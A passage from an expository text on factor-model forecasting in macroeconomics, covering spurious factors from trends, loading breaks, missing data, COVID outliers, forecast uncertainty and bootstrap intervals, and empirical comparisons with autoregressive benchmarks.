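Overestimating is also asymptotically harmless for a forecast, because the error added by a fixed number of surplus components vanishes as T grows. But with ten years of monthly data, nine unnecessary components could cancel a modest gain from the true factors. Liao and colleagues suggest choosing R slightly above the number that an information criterion or eigenvalue ratio gives. For forecasting, such an R makes more sense as the upper limit of a BIC search than as the number of regressors.

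Keeping extra components also doesn't correct the errors that weak factors cause. When Liao and colleagues lowered the factors' strength to 0.6 in the panels with 400 observations, the standard deviation of the t-statistic was about 1.83 whether they kept three, six or twelve components. The inference theorem requires the sum of squared loadings to grow faster than √T ln T. If N and T grow in proportion, the strength must therefore exceed 1/2, but in a finite panel even 0.6 can be too low.

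Macroeconomic forecasts also don't meet the theorem's other conditions. The theorem allows persistent factors, but it requires the idiosyncratic terms and regression errors to be independent over time, and the regression errors to be unrelated to the panel. Overlapping twelve-month targets make the regression errors dependent over time by construction. Liao and colleagues say the most pressing extension is to allow idiosyncratic terms that are weakly dependent over time.

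## What do trends, breaks and missing data do to the estimated factors?

The results so far assume that the series have no trends, the loadings are constant and no observations are missing. Raw macroeconomic panels rarely meet these conditions. Trends and breaks can also create components that the selection rules count as extra factors.

### Factors made of unrelated trends

A random walk is a series whose changes are independent of its past. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, studied the principal components of random walks that have no factor in common. As N and T grow, the kth component explains a share of the variance close to

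6/(πk)².

The first three components explain 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variation, or 83 per cent together. In a panel of independent noise with 200 series and 200 dates, the first component would explain about 2 per cent.

The shares come from the T × T matrix XX′/N, whose entries measure how similar two dates are. Every series in the panel is a random walk, whose neighbouring values are close together, so averaging over many series does not remove the similarity between neighbouring dates. As N grows, the matrix converges to the covariance matrix of a single random walk measured from its own mean.

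If time runs from 0 to 1, the covariance of a random walk at times s and t is proportional to the smaller of the two. An eigenvector becomes a function f with mean zero that satisfies

∫₀¹ min(s, t) f(t) dt + constant = μf(s),

where μ is the eigenvalue. Differentiating once shows that f is flat at both ends, and differentiating again gives −f(s) = μf″(s). The solutions are the cosine waves cos(πks), with eigenvalues 1/(πk)². These eigenvalues sum to 1/6, and dividing each by the sum gives the shares.

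The usual checks do not reveal the problem. Onatski and Wang found that both the scree plot and standard information criteria indicate a few factors. Unit-root tests on the estimated idiosyncratic terms often reject a random walk, so the factors appear to account for the trends. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 50 independent random walks alongside 50 series of pure noise. With 100 dates, the first three components explained 38 per cent of the variance and IC₂ always selected at least two factors. With 400 dates, it always selected at least three.

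This also happens with series that are only close to random walks. In 2009, Harald Uhlig discussed a study that had extracted factors from 245 persistent quarterly series. He simulated unrelated series with similar persistence, and the shares of variance their components explained were so close to the study's that he first suspected a coding error. Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, give a theory for this case. If the fractions of their value that the series carry over from one period to the next are spread between exp(−10/T) and 1, where T is the number of periods, the first component still explains 38 per cent of the variance. With Uhlig's 111 quarters, the lower end of that range is 0.91.

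Plotting the components can suggest whether they are spurious. The first spurious component follows half a cosine wave over the sample, the second a full wave, and the third one and a half waves. Onatski and Wang also advise always comparing the components of the levels with those of the differences. Neither check is conclusive, because a genuine common trend can also look like a slow wave.

He and Zhang (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Factor Models*, propose a test based on the average logarithm of the first k eigenvalues minus the logarithm of the next one. Unrelated trending series produce a characteristic pattern in these gaps, and genuine factors disturb it. In log employment for 58 US sectors, the first component explains about 90 per cent of the variance. Random walks would give only 61 per cent, but unrelated series with smoother trends can give 90, and the test does not reject that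 explanation. Earlier work on similar data had suggested two to four factors. The large first eigenvalue is therefore poor evidence of a common factor in sectoral employment, although the test does not rule one out.

The sample length determines the cycle length of a spurious component. In 40 years of data the second spurious component has a 40-year cycle, and after ten more years it has a 50-year cycle. Such a component can closely fit a trending target's past without containing any information about its future.

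### What differencing cures and costs

Differencing removes the waves because the differences of independent random walks are independent noise. But the researcher must decide whether to difference each series, and the right choice is often unclear. Hamilton and colleagues give the example of one series that keeps 99 per cent of its value each month and another that keeps all of it. The two look almost the same, yet standard practice is to enter the first in levels and the second in changes.

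Leaving the first kind of series in levels is also risky. In a simulated panel with no common factors, where half the series were of this kind and the rest were noise, the first component explained 36 per cent of the variance even with 1,000 dates, and IC₂ always reported at least one factor. Differencing has the opposite drawback of emphasising short-lived movements. McCracken and Ng considered the first component of their transformed FRED-MD panel too volatile to identify business cycles reliably, so they accumulated it over time.

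Hamilton and colleagues avoid the choice by treating every series the same way. They regress its value in month t on a constant and the twelve monthly values ending in month t − 24, then extract components from the residuals. The regression removes any trend and does little to a series that is hard to predict two years ahead. The residuals are two-year forecast errors and mostly reflect unforeseen booms and recessions. In data up to 2014, 98 per cent of official US recession months fell within downturns of the first component, compared with 65 per cent for McCracken and Ng's.

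This method needs a long history because neighbouring two-year forecast errors share most of their shocks. In the panels of random walks and noise, IC₂ correctly selected no factors in 79 per cent of samples with 600 months, but in none of those with 200. With one-month forecast errors, it did so in every sample, even with 100 months. Hamilton and colleagues' consistency proof also requires T to grow faster than N, a condition that earlier results for stationary panels did not need. A component that matches past recessions well is not necessarily a better predictor.

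### Common trends with long memory

Differencing can also hide a genuine factor. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (Ammon, Hartl and Tschernig, 2026) studies factors whose persistence is measured by a continuous parameter d, which is 0 for ordinary stationary factors and 1 for random walks. Between these values, the effects of a shock fade more slowly than geometrically. A factor with d above 1/2 is nonstationary, and its eigenvalue in the levels panel grows like N·T^(2d−1), compared with N for a stationary factor.

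When the data are in levels, the first principal components capture the most persistent factors. Ammon and colleagues prove that principal components recover all the factors up to rotation and that Bai and Ng's criteria select the correct number of factors. Two groups of factors are easier to separate when their orders of integration, d, are further apart.

Their theory also covers a slow trend whose total movement stays modest. Suppose a random-walk factor enters 120 series with loadings of 1 and drifts by about one unit over 480 months, so its monthly changes have a variance of 1/480. Each series also has independent noise of variance 1. In levels, the factor's variance around its sample mean averages about 1/6, so it contributes about 20 to the leading eigenvalue. The noise eigenvalues reach only 2.25, so the factor is easy to find. In first differences, the factor contributes only 120/480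 = 0.25 and the noise variance in each series doubles to 2, which makes the factor undetectable.

The theorems apply only if the idiosyncratic terms are stationary, which rules out Onatski and Wang's problem, so the two results do not conflict. Levels are better when a few common trends drive the panel but misleading when many series have trends of their own. For panels of whole curves, such as death rates by age, Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Attribution of Spurious Factors from High-Dimensional Functional Time Series* that even a few strong trending factors can lead to spurious components.

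Ammon and colleagues apply their method to monthly temperatures at 308 European weather stations from 1960 to 2025. The criterion selects two factors in levels and one after differencing. Estimated average warming between 1960–1990 and 2021–2025 is similar in the two versions, at 2.15 and 2.02 degrees, but its distribution across regions differs. A shared warming trend is plausible on physical grounds, whereas economists seldom have such strong outside evidence for a common trend in a macroeconomic panel.

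Differencing is usually the safer default for forecasting growth over the next year. Missing a random-walk trend then does little harm to the forecast, because the trend's future changes are unpredictable. It does more harm if the target tends to return to the common trend, because the current gap between them helps predict the target's growth. To recover the trend, Bai and Ng (2004) proposed extracting factors from the differenced data and then accumulating them. This works only if the factor is large enough to show up in the differences.

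### Why a break looks like another factor

Suppose that one factor drives a panel, but the loading of series i changes from aᵢ to bᵢ at some date. Let G₁ equal the factor before the break and zero afterwards, and let G₂ equal zero before the break and the factor afterwards. Then

xᵢₜ = aᵢG₁ₜ + bᵢG₂ₜ + eᵢₜ,

which is a model with two factors and constant loadings. In general, a break can turn r factors into as many as 2r. If every loading changes by the same proportion, no factor appears, because the break only rescales the original one.

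Suppose the factor has unit variance, the panel has 100 series, and the loadings change halfway through the sample. If the old and new loadings both have a mean square of 1 and their products average ρ, the common part of the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 50(1 + ρ) and 50(1 − ρ). Even a moderate change in the loadings, with ρ = 0.8, gives a second eigenvalue of 10, which is large enough that the usual criteria would keep a second factor. Jörg Breitung and Sandra Eickmeier showed in 2011 that ignoring breaks leads to overestimating the number of factors in this way.

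In this example, the first component follows the true factor on the same scale throughout the sample. The second is a multiple of the factor that changes sign, but not size, at the break. The two components are uncorrelated over the whole sample, but they move together in the first half and in opposite directions in the second.

There are several tests for this change. *Least Squares Estimation of Large Dimensional Threshold Factor Models* (Massacci, 2017) explains that the tests of Chen and coauthors and of Han and Inoue check whether the covariance matrix of the estimated factors differs between periods. Breitung and Eickmeier instead test whether the loadings themselves are stable. Other methods estimate the date of the break. In Massacci's model, the loadings can switch back and forth, depending on whether an observed variable is above a threshold. Using an index of policy uncertainty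 as that variable, he finds that financial series are more closely connected when uncertainty is high.

A rejection does not necessarily mean that the loadings broke. Rabobank's *Backcasting the US economy with dynamic factor models* repeats Stock and Watson's warning that the tests can also reject because of changing residual variances or a break in the factors' own dynamics. Gradual drift in the loadings can also cause a rejection.

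### How much instability a forecast can tolerate

Stock and Watson proved early on that principal components remain consistent if the loadings vary somewhat over time, but their result required far more series than dates. Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012) found in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability* that PCA can tolerate larger instabilities than earlier calculations had suggested. Under one of their conditions, which Massacci restates, up to about √N of the N series can have a break without slowing the convergence of the estimated factors.

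A rough calculation shows where √N comes from. If B of the N series break, they distort the estimated factor by an amount of order B/N. Averaging over idiosyncratic terms already leaves an error of order 1/√N, so the distortion is no larger than that error if B is at most about √N, or about 11 of 120 series. If a fixed proportion of the series break, the distortion does not vanish as N grows.

Even widespread breaks may do limited damage to forecasts. In simulations that Bates and colleagues calibrated to an empirical application, unstable loadings had a limited effect on the estimated factor space and on diffusion index forecasts, but a larger effect on the estimated number of factors. With the halfway break, for example, the criteria select two factors, but the first component alone still tracks the true one with only slightly more noise.

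A recent break is more harmful. If the break in the example came nine tenths of the way through the sample, the first component would mostly reflect the old loadings. After the break, a given movement in the factor would move this component only 83 per cent as much as before. A regression fitted mainly to earlier data would then understate the factor's current effect by about a sixth. Adding the second component corrects this bias, but the regression then in effect estimates the current coefficient from only the last tenth of the sample. With 480 months, that is 48 observations, so the estimate is noisier.

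### Missing values and unequal release dates

Principal components require a complete table, but some series start late, some are quarterly, and others have gaps. The simplest response is to drop incomplete series, which McCracken and Ng found made almost no difference to the factors in their original dataset.

Stock and Watson used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm to keep all 215 series. The algorithm fills each gap with a guess, such as the series' mean, and computes the principal components. It then replaces each guess with the estimated common component λ̂ᵢ′F̂ₜ, recomputes the principal components, and repeats until the values stop changing. The procedure minimises the squared residuals over the observed entries only.

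Suppose that 40 of 120 series with equal loadings are missing in one month. Filling the gaps with the mean, which is zero after standardisation, shrinks the estimated factor to about two thirds of its correct value. On the second pass, the algorithm fills the gaps with values based on this estimate, and the factor rises to 89 per cent of its correct value. On the third it reaches 96 per cent, and each further pass removes two thirds of the remaining bias.

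More recent methods avoid the iteration and provide standard errors for the filled-in values. In 2021, Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed estimating the factors from the series with complete histories and the loadings from the dates on which every series is available, then using a regression to align the two. Ruoxuan Xiong and Markus Pelger compute each covariance from the dates on which both series are observed and extract the components from the resulting covariance matrix. Their theory allows the pattern of gaps to depend on the loadings, which matters if, for example, statistical agencies collect the most cyclical series first.

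For forecasters, gaps at the end of the sample matter most. Financial prices and business surveys are available almost at once, while data on trade and inventories arrive weeks later. The most recent factor value, from which the forecast starts, is therefore estimated from the fewest series. If only 30 of 120 similar series are available, its standard error is twice as large as it will be once all 120 have arrived.

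The Kalman filter reduces this error by using the factor's persistence. It predicts this month's factor from last month's, then revises the prediction as each new series arrives, giving more weight to series with less noise. Suppose the factor has unit variance, carries over 0.8 of its value each month, and had a known value last month. Suppose also that ten series have arrived, each with a loading of 0.5 and an idiosyncratic variance of 0.75.

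| Information used | Standard error with 10 series | Standard error with 120 series |
|---|---|---|
| This month's series only | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Series and last month's factor | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The filter helps considerably early in the month but hardly at all once the panel is complete. To use it, the forecaster has to model how the factors evolve. A common approach, due to Doz, Giannone and Reichlin, is to estimate that model from principal components and then run the filter. When the economy changes suddenly, the filter gives too much weight to last month, so the forecast reacts late.

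### April 2020

The pandemic caused movements so large that the usual treatment of outliers no longer worked. McCracken and Ng apply Stock and Watson's ten-interquartile-range rule to FRED-MD. Hamilton and colleagues report that, on data up to late 2024, this rule would discard the observations for 40 of the 126 series in April 2020 alone. Even without those observations, the first component falls so far that earlier recessions are barely visible on the same graph. The Chicago Fed changed its treatment of outliers, but its index still shows an unprecedented drop.

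One extreme month can change the direction of the leading component, as a crash in share returns can. It also raises the series' standard deviation, so standardising shrinks the other months too much. If a series has 700 monthly changes with a standard deviation of 1 and one further change of −30, standardising shrinks the other 700 by about a third.

The two-year forecast errors are less sensitive because each is the sum of about 24 monthly shocks. If the shocks are independent, the excess kurtosis of the sum, a measure of how heavy its tails are, is 1/24 of that of a single shock. Under this method, only two series, new claims for unemployment insurance and the number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, count as outliers in April 2020. The resulting component shows a recession comparable in size to earlier ones. It also jumps in April 2022, because the regression predicts that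 month from data recorded in the depths of the lockdown. Hamilton and colleagues interpret the jump as evidence of a strong recovery, but it seems reasonable to attribute at least part of it to the unusual starting point.

Treating the extreme values as missing protects the loadings, but a forecaster who did this in May 2020 would have discarded the most important news about the economy. A compromise is to estimate the loadings without the pandemic months and then use those loadings to compute the factors for every month. If the forecasting regression includes the spring of 2020, a few observations can largely determine its coefficients too. Because the economy rebounded quickly, the regression would then predict an equally rapid recovery from any later recession.

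## How does estimating the factors affect a forecast and its margin of error?

Errors in the estimated factors can distort the regression coefficients used in a diffusion index forecast, and the error in the latest factor value also passes directly into the forecast.

Stock and Watson proved that, when the factors are strong, the forecast approaches the one that the true factors and coefficients would give as N and T grow, whatever their relative rates of growth. The theorem does not give the size of the difference in a given panel, so it cannot supply a margin of error. Bai and Ng derived one in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2006).

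### Factor errors in the regression

Take a single factor with unit variance and the forecasting regression

yₜ₊ₕ = a + βFₜ + εₜ₊ₕ.

Suppose the estimated factor equals Fₜ plus an error with variance ω. If the idiosyncratic terms are independent with variance σ² and the average squared loading is c, then ω is σ²/(cN). The error increases the regressor's variance but not its covariance with the target, so the estimated slope tends to β/(1 + ω) instead of β. This bias is of order 1/N and the slope's standard error is of order 1/√T, so the bias is negligible relative to the standard error if √T/N is small.

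Bai and Ng prove that if √T/N tends to zero, the least-squares coefficients have the same normal limit as they would if the factors were known, and the usual standard errors are valid. The same holds for vector autoregressions that include estimated factors.

Other estimated regressors usually cause more trouble than estimated factors. In the case Adrian Pagan analysed in 1984, the regressor comes from a first regression with a few parameters. An error in estimating one of those parameters affects the regressor at every date, so it does not average out in the second regression. The error in an estimated factor comes mainly from each date's own idiosyncratic terms, and these errors largely cancel across dates.

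### Three parts of the forecast variance

If s² is the variance of the shock ε and the shocks are independent over time, the variance of the forecast error in the one-factor case is approximately

s² + s²(1 + F_T²)/T + β²ω.

The forecast error variance has three parts, which come from the future shock, uncertainty about the coefficients (of order 1/T), and uncertainty about the latest factor value (of order 1/N). The last two add up because past shocks to the target cause the coefficient errors, while the latest idiosyncratic terms cause the factor error.

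Suppose a panel has 120 series and 500 months, with loadings of 0.5 and idiosyncratic variances of 0.75, so ω is 0.025. The target has unit variance, β is 0.5 and s² is 0.75. The table also gives intervals for the conditional mean, a + βF_T, which is the average outcome given the current factor. If the target is inflation, this is expected inflation.

| | Factor at its mean | Factor two standard deviations below |
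|---|---|---|
| Future shock | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| Coefficients | 0.0015 | 0.0075 |
| Latest factor value | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 95% interval for the outcome | ±1.71 | ±1.71 |
| 95% interval for the conditional mean | ±0.17 | ±0.23 |

The future shock accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variance of the forecast error. Without any estimation error, the interval for the outcome would still be ±1.70.

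The conditional mean excludes the shock, so its interval reflects only estimation error. When the factor is at its mean, 81 per cent of the variance comes from the factor estimate. An interval that ignored this part would be ±0.08 and contain the true conditional mean only 61 per cent of the time. Doubling the number of series would narrow the correct interval from ±0.17 to ±0.13, whereas doubling the number of months would narrow it only to ±0.16.

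The coefficient part is larger for forecasts of growth over the next year, because neighbouring monthly observations of the target share eleven months, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose that ε is the sum of twelve independent monthly shocks unrelated to the factor, and that the factor carries over 0.9 of its value each month. The variance of the estimated intercept is then 12 times as large as with independent errors, and the variance of the estimated slope is about 8 times as large. The coefficient part rises to 0.018 in the first column and 0.067 in the second, both well above the factor part. The intervals for the conditional mean widen to ±0.31 and ±0.53.

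### Coverage with correlated idiosyncratic terms

Correlation between idiosyncratic terms makes the factor estimate less accurate. Bai and Ng simulated forecasts four periods ahead in panels with two factors. In one design, the correlation between idiosyncratic terms was 0.5 for neighbouring series in the list and halved with each additional place between them. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value.

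| N | T | Conditional mean, formula ignoring the correlation | Conditional mean, formula allowing for it | Outcome, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 73% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 400 | 80% | 94% | 95% |
| 200 | 200 | 86% | 93% | 95% |

The second formula estimates the covariances between idiosyncratic terms by averaging over time, but it uses only about √N or √T series, whichever is smaller. With 200 series and 200 dates, that is about 14 series. If it used the whole panel, the estimated factor error would be zero, because PCA makes each date's residuals orthogonal to the estimated loadings, so the residuals weighted by those loadings sum to zero.

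Bai and Ng used the first series in the list, which were correlated with one another in their design. In a real panel, the result depends on which series the analyst picks. An analyst who picked fourteen series from unrelated parts of the economy would miss most of the correlation within each part.

The intervals for the outcome are accurate throughout, mainly because the shock accounts for most of their width, but also because the residuals of the forecasting regression already contain the effect of past factor errors. In the 120-series example, the variance of the residuals is about 0.756 instead of 0.750. Adding the factor part therefore counts some of the uncertainty twice, which makes the interval very slightly too wide.

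This protection is weaker when the latest factor value is less accurate than earlier ones. If only 30 of the 120 series are available for the current month, ω is 0.1 for that month. If the factor is at its mean, the interval for the conditional mean then widens from ±0.17 to ±0.32, and the interval for the outcome widens from ±1.71 to ±1.73.

### Bias in the coefficients

The size of the bias depends on how noisy the series are as well as on √T/N, so the low ratio of 0.19 in the 120-series example doesn't guarantee a small bias. In *Bootstrapping factor-augmented regression models* (2011 working paper, published in 2014), Gonçalves and Perron derive the bias when √T/N tends to a positive constant. Sydney Ludvigson and Serena Ng had earlier found it in a regression with no predictors besides the factors.

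With one factor and no other predictors, the bias is approximately −2ωβ. Here that is −0.025, about two thirds in size of the slope's standard error of 0.039. A nominal 95 per cent interval for the slope would contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time with 120 series, and about 66 per cent of the time with 50.

The bias is proportional to the factor's effect, so it disappears if the factor has no effect. A test of whether the factors help to predict the target at all therefore remains valid. If the regression also includes lags of the target that are correlated with the factor, their coefficients are biased too, because they pick up part of the effect that the noisy factor estimate misses.

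The figure of 2ωβ is twice the simple attenuation described earlier because the theory uses a different scale for the factor. The data do not determine that scale, so Bai and Ng compare the estimate with the coefficient on a factor whose rotation depends on the sample. Jiang and Yamagata (2025), in *An alternative bootstrap procedure for factor-augmented regression models*, consider two other rotations. One also depends on the sample but typically gives a smaller bias. The other depends only on the true factors and loadings, and they recommend it for testing linear restrictions on the coefficients.

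In the one-factor case, the bias to first order is zero with the sample-dependent rotation and −ωβ/2 with the population rotation. Much of the apparent bias therefore comes from the choice of rotation. Even with the population rotation, the bias is only 0.16 standard errors in the example.

Correcting this bias would make forecasts worse. The slope β/(1 + ω) is the best weight to put on a noisy measurement of the factor, and raising it to β would give the noise too much influence. The best weight is even lower if the latest value is unusually noisy. For example, it is β/1.1 instead of β/1.025 when only 30 series are available. Correcting the bias is useful when the goal is to estimate the coefficient itself.

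### Bootstrap intervals

Gonçalves and Perron use a bootstrap to reproduce both the bias and the spread of the coefficients. It has two steps, which the analyst repeats many times:

1. Build an artificial panel by adding randomly altered residuals to the estimated common components, and extract the factors again.
2. Build an artificial target from the fitted regression and altered regression residuals, then regress it on the newly extracted factors.

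In the artificial data, the original estimates are the true factors and coefficients. The analyst can therefore measure how far the new estimates are from them and use these differences to construct an interval.

If √T/N tends to zero, the second step alone is enough in theory. In practice, skipping the first step can reduce accuracy. Gonçalves and Perron cite simulations by Yohei Yamamoto in which a bootstrap that did not re-estimate the factors performed worse in vector autoregressions.

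If √T/N does not tend to zero, the artificial panels must also reproduce the correlation between idiosyncratic terms, since the bias depends on it. The simplest version of the method multiplies each residual by its own random number, which destroys this correlation. Gonçalves and Perron (2018), in *Bootstrapping factor models with cross sectional dependence*, show that redrawing whole months, which keeps each month's residuals together, is also invalid here. The loading-weighted sum of each month's residuals is zero, the same orthogonality that makes the covariance formula fail, so redrawing whole months removes the averaging error that causes the bias. Gonçalves and Perron instead estimate the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic terms with a method that sets small covariances to zero.

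In the final comparison, Gonçalves and Perron multiply each bootstrap estimate by a rotation matrix that varies from one artificial sample to the next, which adds some randomness. Jiang and Yamagata instead rotate the coefficient with which they compare the estimate. In their simulations, this generally approximates the distribution better and removes more of the bias, with both strong and weak factors.

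For targets more than one period ahead, the artificial regression errors also need to be correlated over time. *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation* describes two ways to generate such errors. In simulations with correlated errors, both gave coefficient intervals with better coverage than the normal approximation or a bootstrap that treated the errors as independent.

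### Weaker factors

With a factor of strength α, ω shrinks at the rate 1/N^α, so the condition for ignoring the effect of factor estimation error on the coefficients becomes √T/N^α → 0. For N = 120 series, T = 500 months and α = 0.5, this ratio is about 2.

If only 11 of the 120 series respond to the factor, still with loadings of 0.5, ω rises from 0.025 to 0.27. When the factor is at its mean, the interval for the conditional mean then widens from ±0.17 to ±0.52, but the interval for the outcome widens only from ±1.71 to ±1.77.

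The coefficient interval has worse coverage. Even with the population rotation, the estimate is on average 1.4 standard errors too small, so a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true coefficient only about 71 per cent of the time. The forecasts are also too close to the average when the factor is extreme. If the factor is two standard deviations below its mean, the conditional mean is 1 below average, but the typical forecast is only 0.79 below.

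Bai and Ng later derived how accurate the estimated factors are when loadings are weaker, and Jiang and Yamagata prove that their bootstrap is valid when factors differ in strength. A valid bootstrap makes the reported uncertainty more accurate, but it cannot recover information about the factor that the 11 series do not contain.

### Heavy tails and changing variance

The outcome interval is more sensitive to the shock's distribution than to the factor estimates. Bai and Ng assume the shock is normal, because a single future shock does not average out. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for factor models* removes this assumption by drawing future shocks from the regression residuals. Even with normal shocks, its intervals are more accurate than Bai and Ng's when the panel has relatively few series.

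Changes in the shock's variance are a separate problem. Suppose the variance is 0.5 in four months out of five and 1.75 in the fifth, so it still averages 0.75. An interval of ±1.70 then contains the outcome 98 per cent of the time in calm months but only 80 per cent in turbulent ones. Its overall coverage is close to 95 per cent, so an evaluation over all months would miss the low coverage in turbulent months.

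In Barigozzi and D'Innocenzo's model of changing factor means and variances, the predicted mean μₜ follows

μₜ₊₁ = φμₜ + kuₜ,

where φ and k are constants and uₜ is a scaled score, the derivative of the log-likelihood of the latest factor value with respect to its mean. For a normal distribution, uₜ is the surprise Fₜ − μₜ. For a t distribution with m degrees of freedom, the surprise is divided by 1 + (surprise/scale)²/m. With five degrees of freedom, a surprise of five scale units changes the predicted mean by only as much as a surprise of one, so a single extreme month has limited influence. It can still distort the PCA step that comes first. A similar equation updates the variances.

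Their prediction intervals are for the conditional mean and variance of a series' common component. An interval for the series itself would also have to cover the factor's next shock and the idiosyncratic term. With normal updates, the variance of the predicted mean has parts of order 1/N and 1/T, as in Bai and Ng. N and T can grow at any relative speed. With t updates, the theory omits the 1/N part and requires T/N to tend to zero. That condition poorly describes a panel of 120 series and 500 months, where T/N is about 4.

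The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals in their one-factor simulations. The joint model lets the mean and variance change together.

| Shocks to the factor | N = T | Mean | Variance | Mean, joint model | Variance, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 95% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 200 | 92% | 90% | 93% | 89% |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 93% |

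Each figure comes from 300 simulated samples and has a standard error of one to two percentage points. The intervals for variances are somewhat too narrow in the smaller panels, particularly in the joint model. All the simulated panels have at least 200 series and strong factors, so coverage could be lower in a typical macroeconomic panel.

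## Have factor forecasts beaten simpler forecasts in macroeconomics?

The usual benchmark is an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own past values alone. Unless stated otherwise, the figures in this section are a forecast's mean squared error divided by the autoregression's. A figure of 0.8 means a mean squared error 20 per cent smaller than the autoregression's, and a figure above 1 means the autoregression did better.

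### Stock and Watson's experiment

In their 2002 paper, Stock and Watson used their 215 monthly series to forecast four measures of real activity and four price indexes. They simulated forecasts 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, starting in January 1970 and ending with outcomes in December 1998.

The comparison included three other models besides an autoregression with up to six lags. A vector autoregression predicted real activity, inflation and the Treasury bill rate jointly from four lags of each. A leading-indicator model used eleven well-known predictors for real activity and eight for inflation. A Phillips curve predicted only inflation, using unemployment, the relative price of food and energy, and a variable for the price controls of the early 1970s.

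The table shows forecast errors at the 12-month horizon. In the "chosen by BIC" column, BIC selected up to four factors, their lags and the target's own lags again each month. The last column uses two factors and no lags for the real variables, and one factor plus the target's own lags for prices.

| Target | Leading indicators | Phillips curve | Vector autoregression | Factors, chosen by BIC | One or two factors |
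|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | – | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Real personal income | 0.97 | – | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | – | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Payroll employment | 0.89 | – | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
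| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

For industrial production growth over the year, the autoregression's typical error was 4.9 percentage points. The factor forecast's mean squared error was 0.57 times the autoregression's, so its typical error was about 3.7 points.

For real activity, the advantage of the BIC-chosen factor forecasts over leading indicators grew with the horizon. At six months the two methods were about equally accurate for industrial production (relative errors of 0.69 and 0.70), and leading indicators were clearly better for employment (0.75 against 0.94). At 24 months the leading-indicator model did worse than the autoregression for all four real variables, while the factor forecasts had relative errors between 0.57 and 0.82. For prices, by contrast, the factor forecasts beat leading indicators for all four indexes at six months, but at 24 months leading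 indicators were better for three of the four, including producer prices (0.65 against 0.82).

The first factor mainly reflected output and employment and explained 14 per cent of the panel's variance. By itself it did not help forecast industrial production, with a relative error of 1.03. Adding the second factor, which reflected interest rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilisation, reduced the error to 0.55. Further factors helped little. Inflation forecasts needed only one factor, but they also needed inflation's own lags. Without those lags, the 12-month factor forecasts of the four price indexes had errors 1.3 to 2.4 times the autoregression's.

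These gains are estimated imprecisely. The relative error of 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, because the 29 years contain only a few recessions and recoveries. A second test gives stronger evidence. Stock and Watson regressed the outcome on a weighted average of the two forecasts. The estimated weight on the factor forecast was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.13, so the factors contained information that the series' own past did not.

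Hindsight also favors both models in this comparison. The leading indicators were on the list partly because they had forecast well in the preceding two decades, which makes that model look better than it should. Nobody in 1970 could have known that one or two factors would do best, so the BIC column is a fairer guide to what a forecaster would have achieved with the factor model.

### Would it have worked with the data available at the time?

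Stock and Watson used the data as they stood in May 1999, after years of revisions. Revisions to GDP average more than one percentage point of annualised growth, according to earlier research that Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) cite in *MACROCAST*.

Bernanke and Boivin (2003), in *Monetary policy in a data-rich environment*, tested whether this mattered. They made forecasts using 78 series as a forecaster would have seen them each month, then repeated them with revised versions of the same series and with Stock and Watson's full panel. All three sets of forecasts used three factors and the target's own lags. The table gives the errors of the 12-month-ahead forecasts for 1970 to 1998.

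| Target | 78 series, real-time | Same 78 series, revised | 215 series, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Industrial production | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Revisions made almost no difference, but broadening the panel made a large difference. The smaller panel lacked detail on employment, hours, housing, orders and inventories, and many of its series were share prices, interest rates and components of price indexes, which statistical agencies revise little or not at all. Revisions to the additional series could therefore still account for part of the larger panel's success.

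Bernanke and Boivin also compared the factor forecasts with the Greenbook forecasts, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings. For unemployment between 1970 and 1995, forecasts from the full revised panel were about as accurate as the Greenbook's at every horizon up to four quarters. Factor forecasts from real-time data had root mean squared errors 17 to 30 per cent larger than the Greenbook's. An equal-weighted average of the Greenbook and full-panel forecasts was 5 to 8 per cent more accurate than the Greenbook alone, but it used revised data that the staff did not have.

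### After 1985

US growth and inflation became much steadier from the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. In *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009) compared forecasts for 1971–1984 with forecasts for 1985–2002. They extracted factors from 131 monthly series and re-estimated every model on the latest ten years of data.

Their own benchmark is a constant forecast. Dividing the factor model's relative error by the autoregression's gives the comparison used here.

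| Target | 3 months, 1971–84 | 3 months, 1985–2002 | 12 months, 1971–84 | 12 months, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Real personal income | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Payroll employment | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Consumer prices | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 1.08 |

Before 1985, the factors improved on the autoregression for every target in the table. Afterwards, they still improved forecasts of unemployment and personal income a few months ahead, but at 12 months the autoregression did about as well or better for all five targets.

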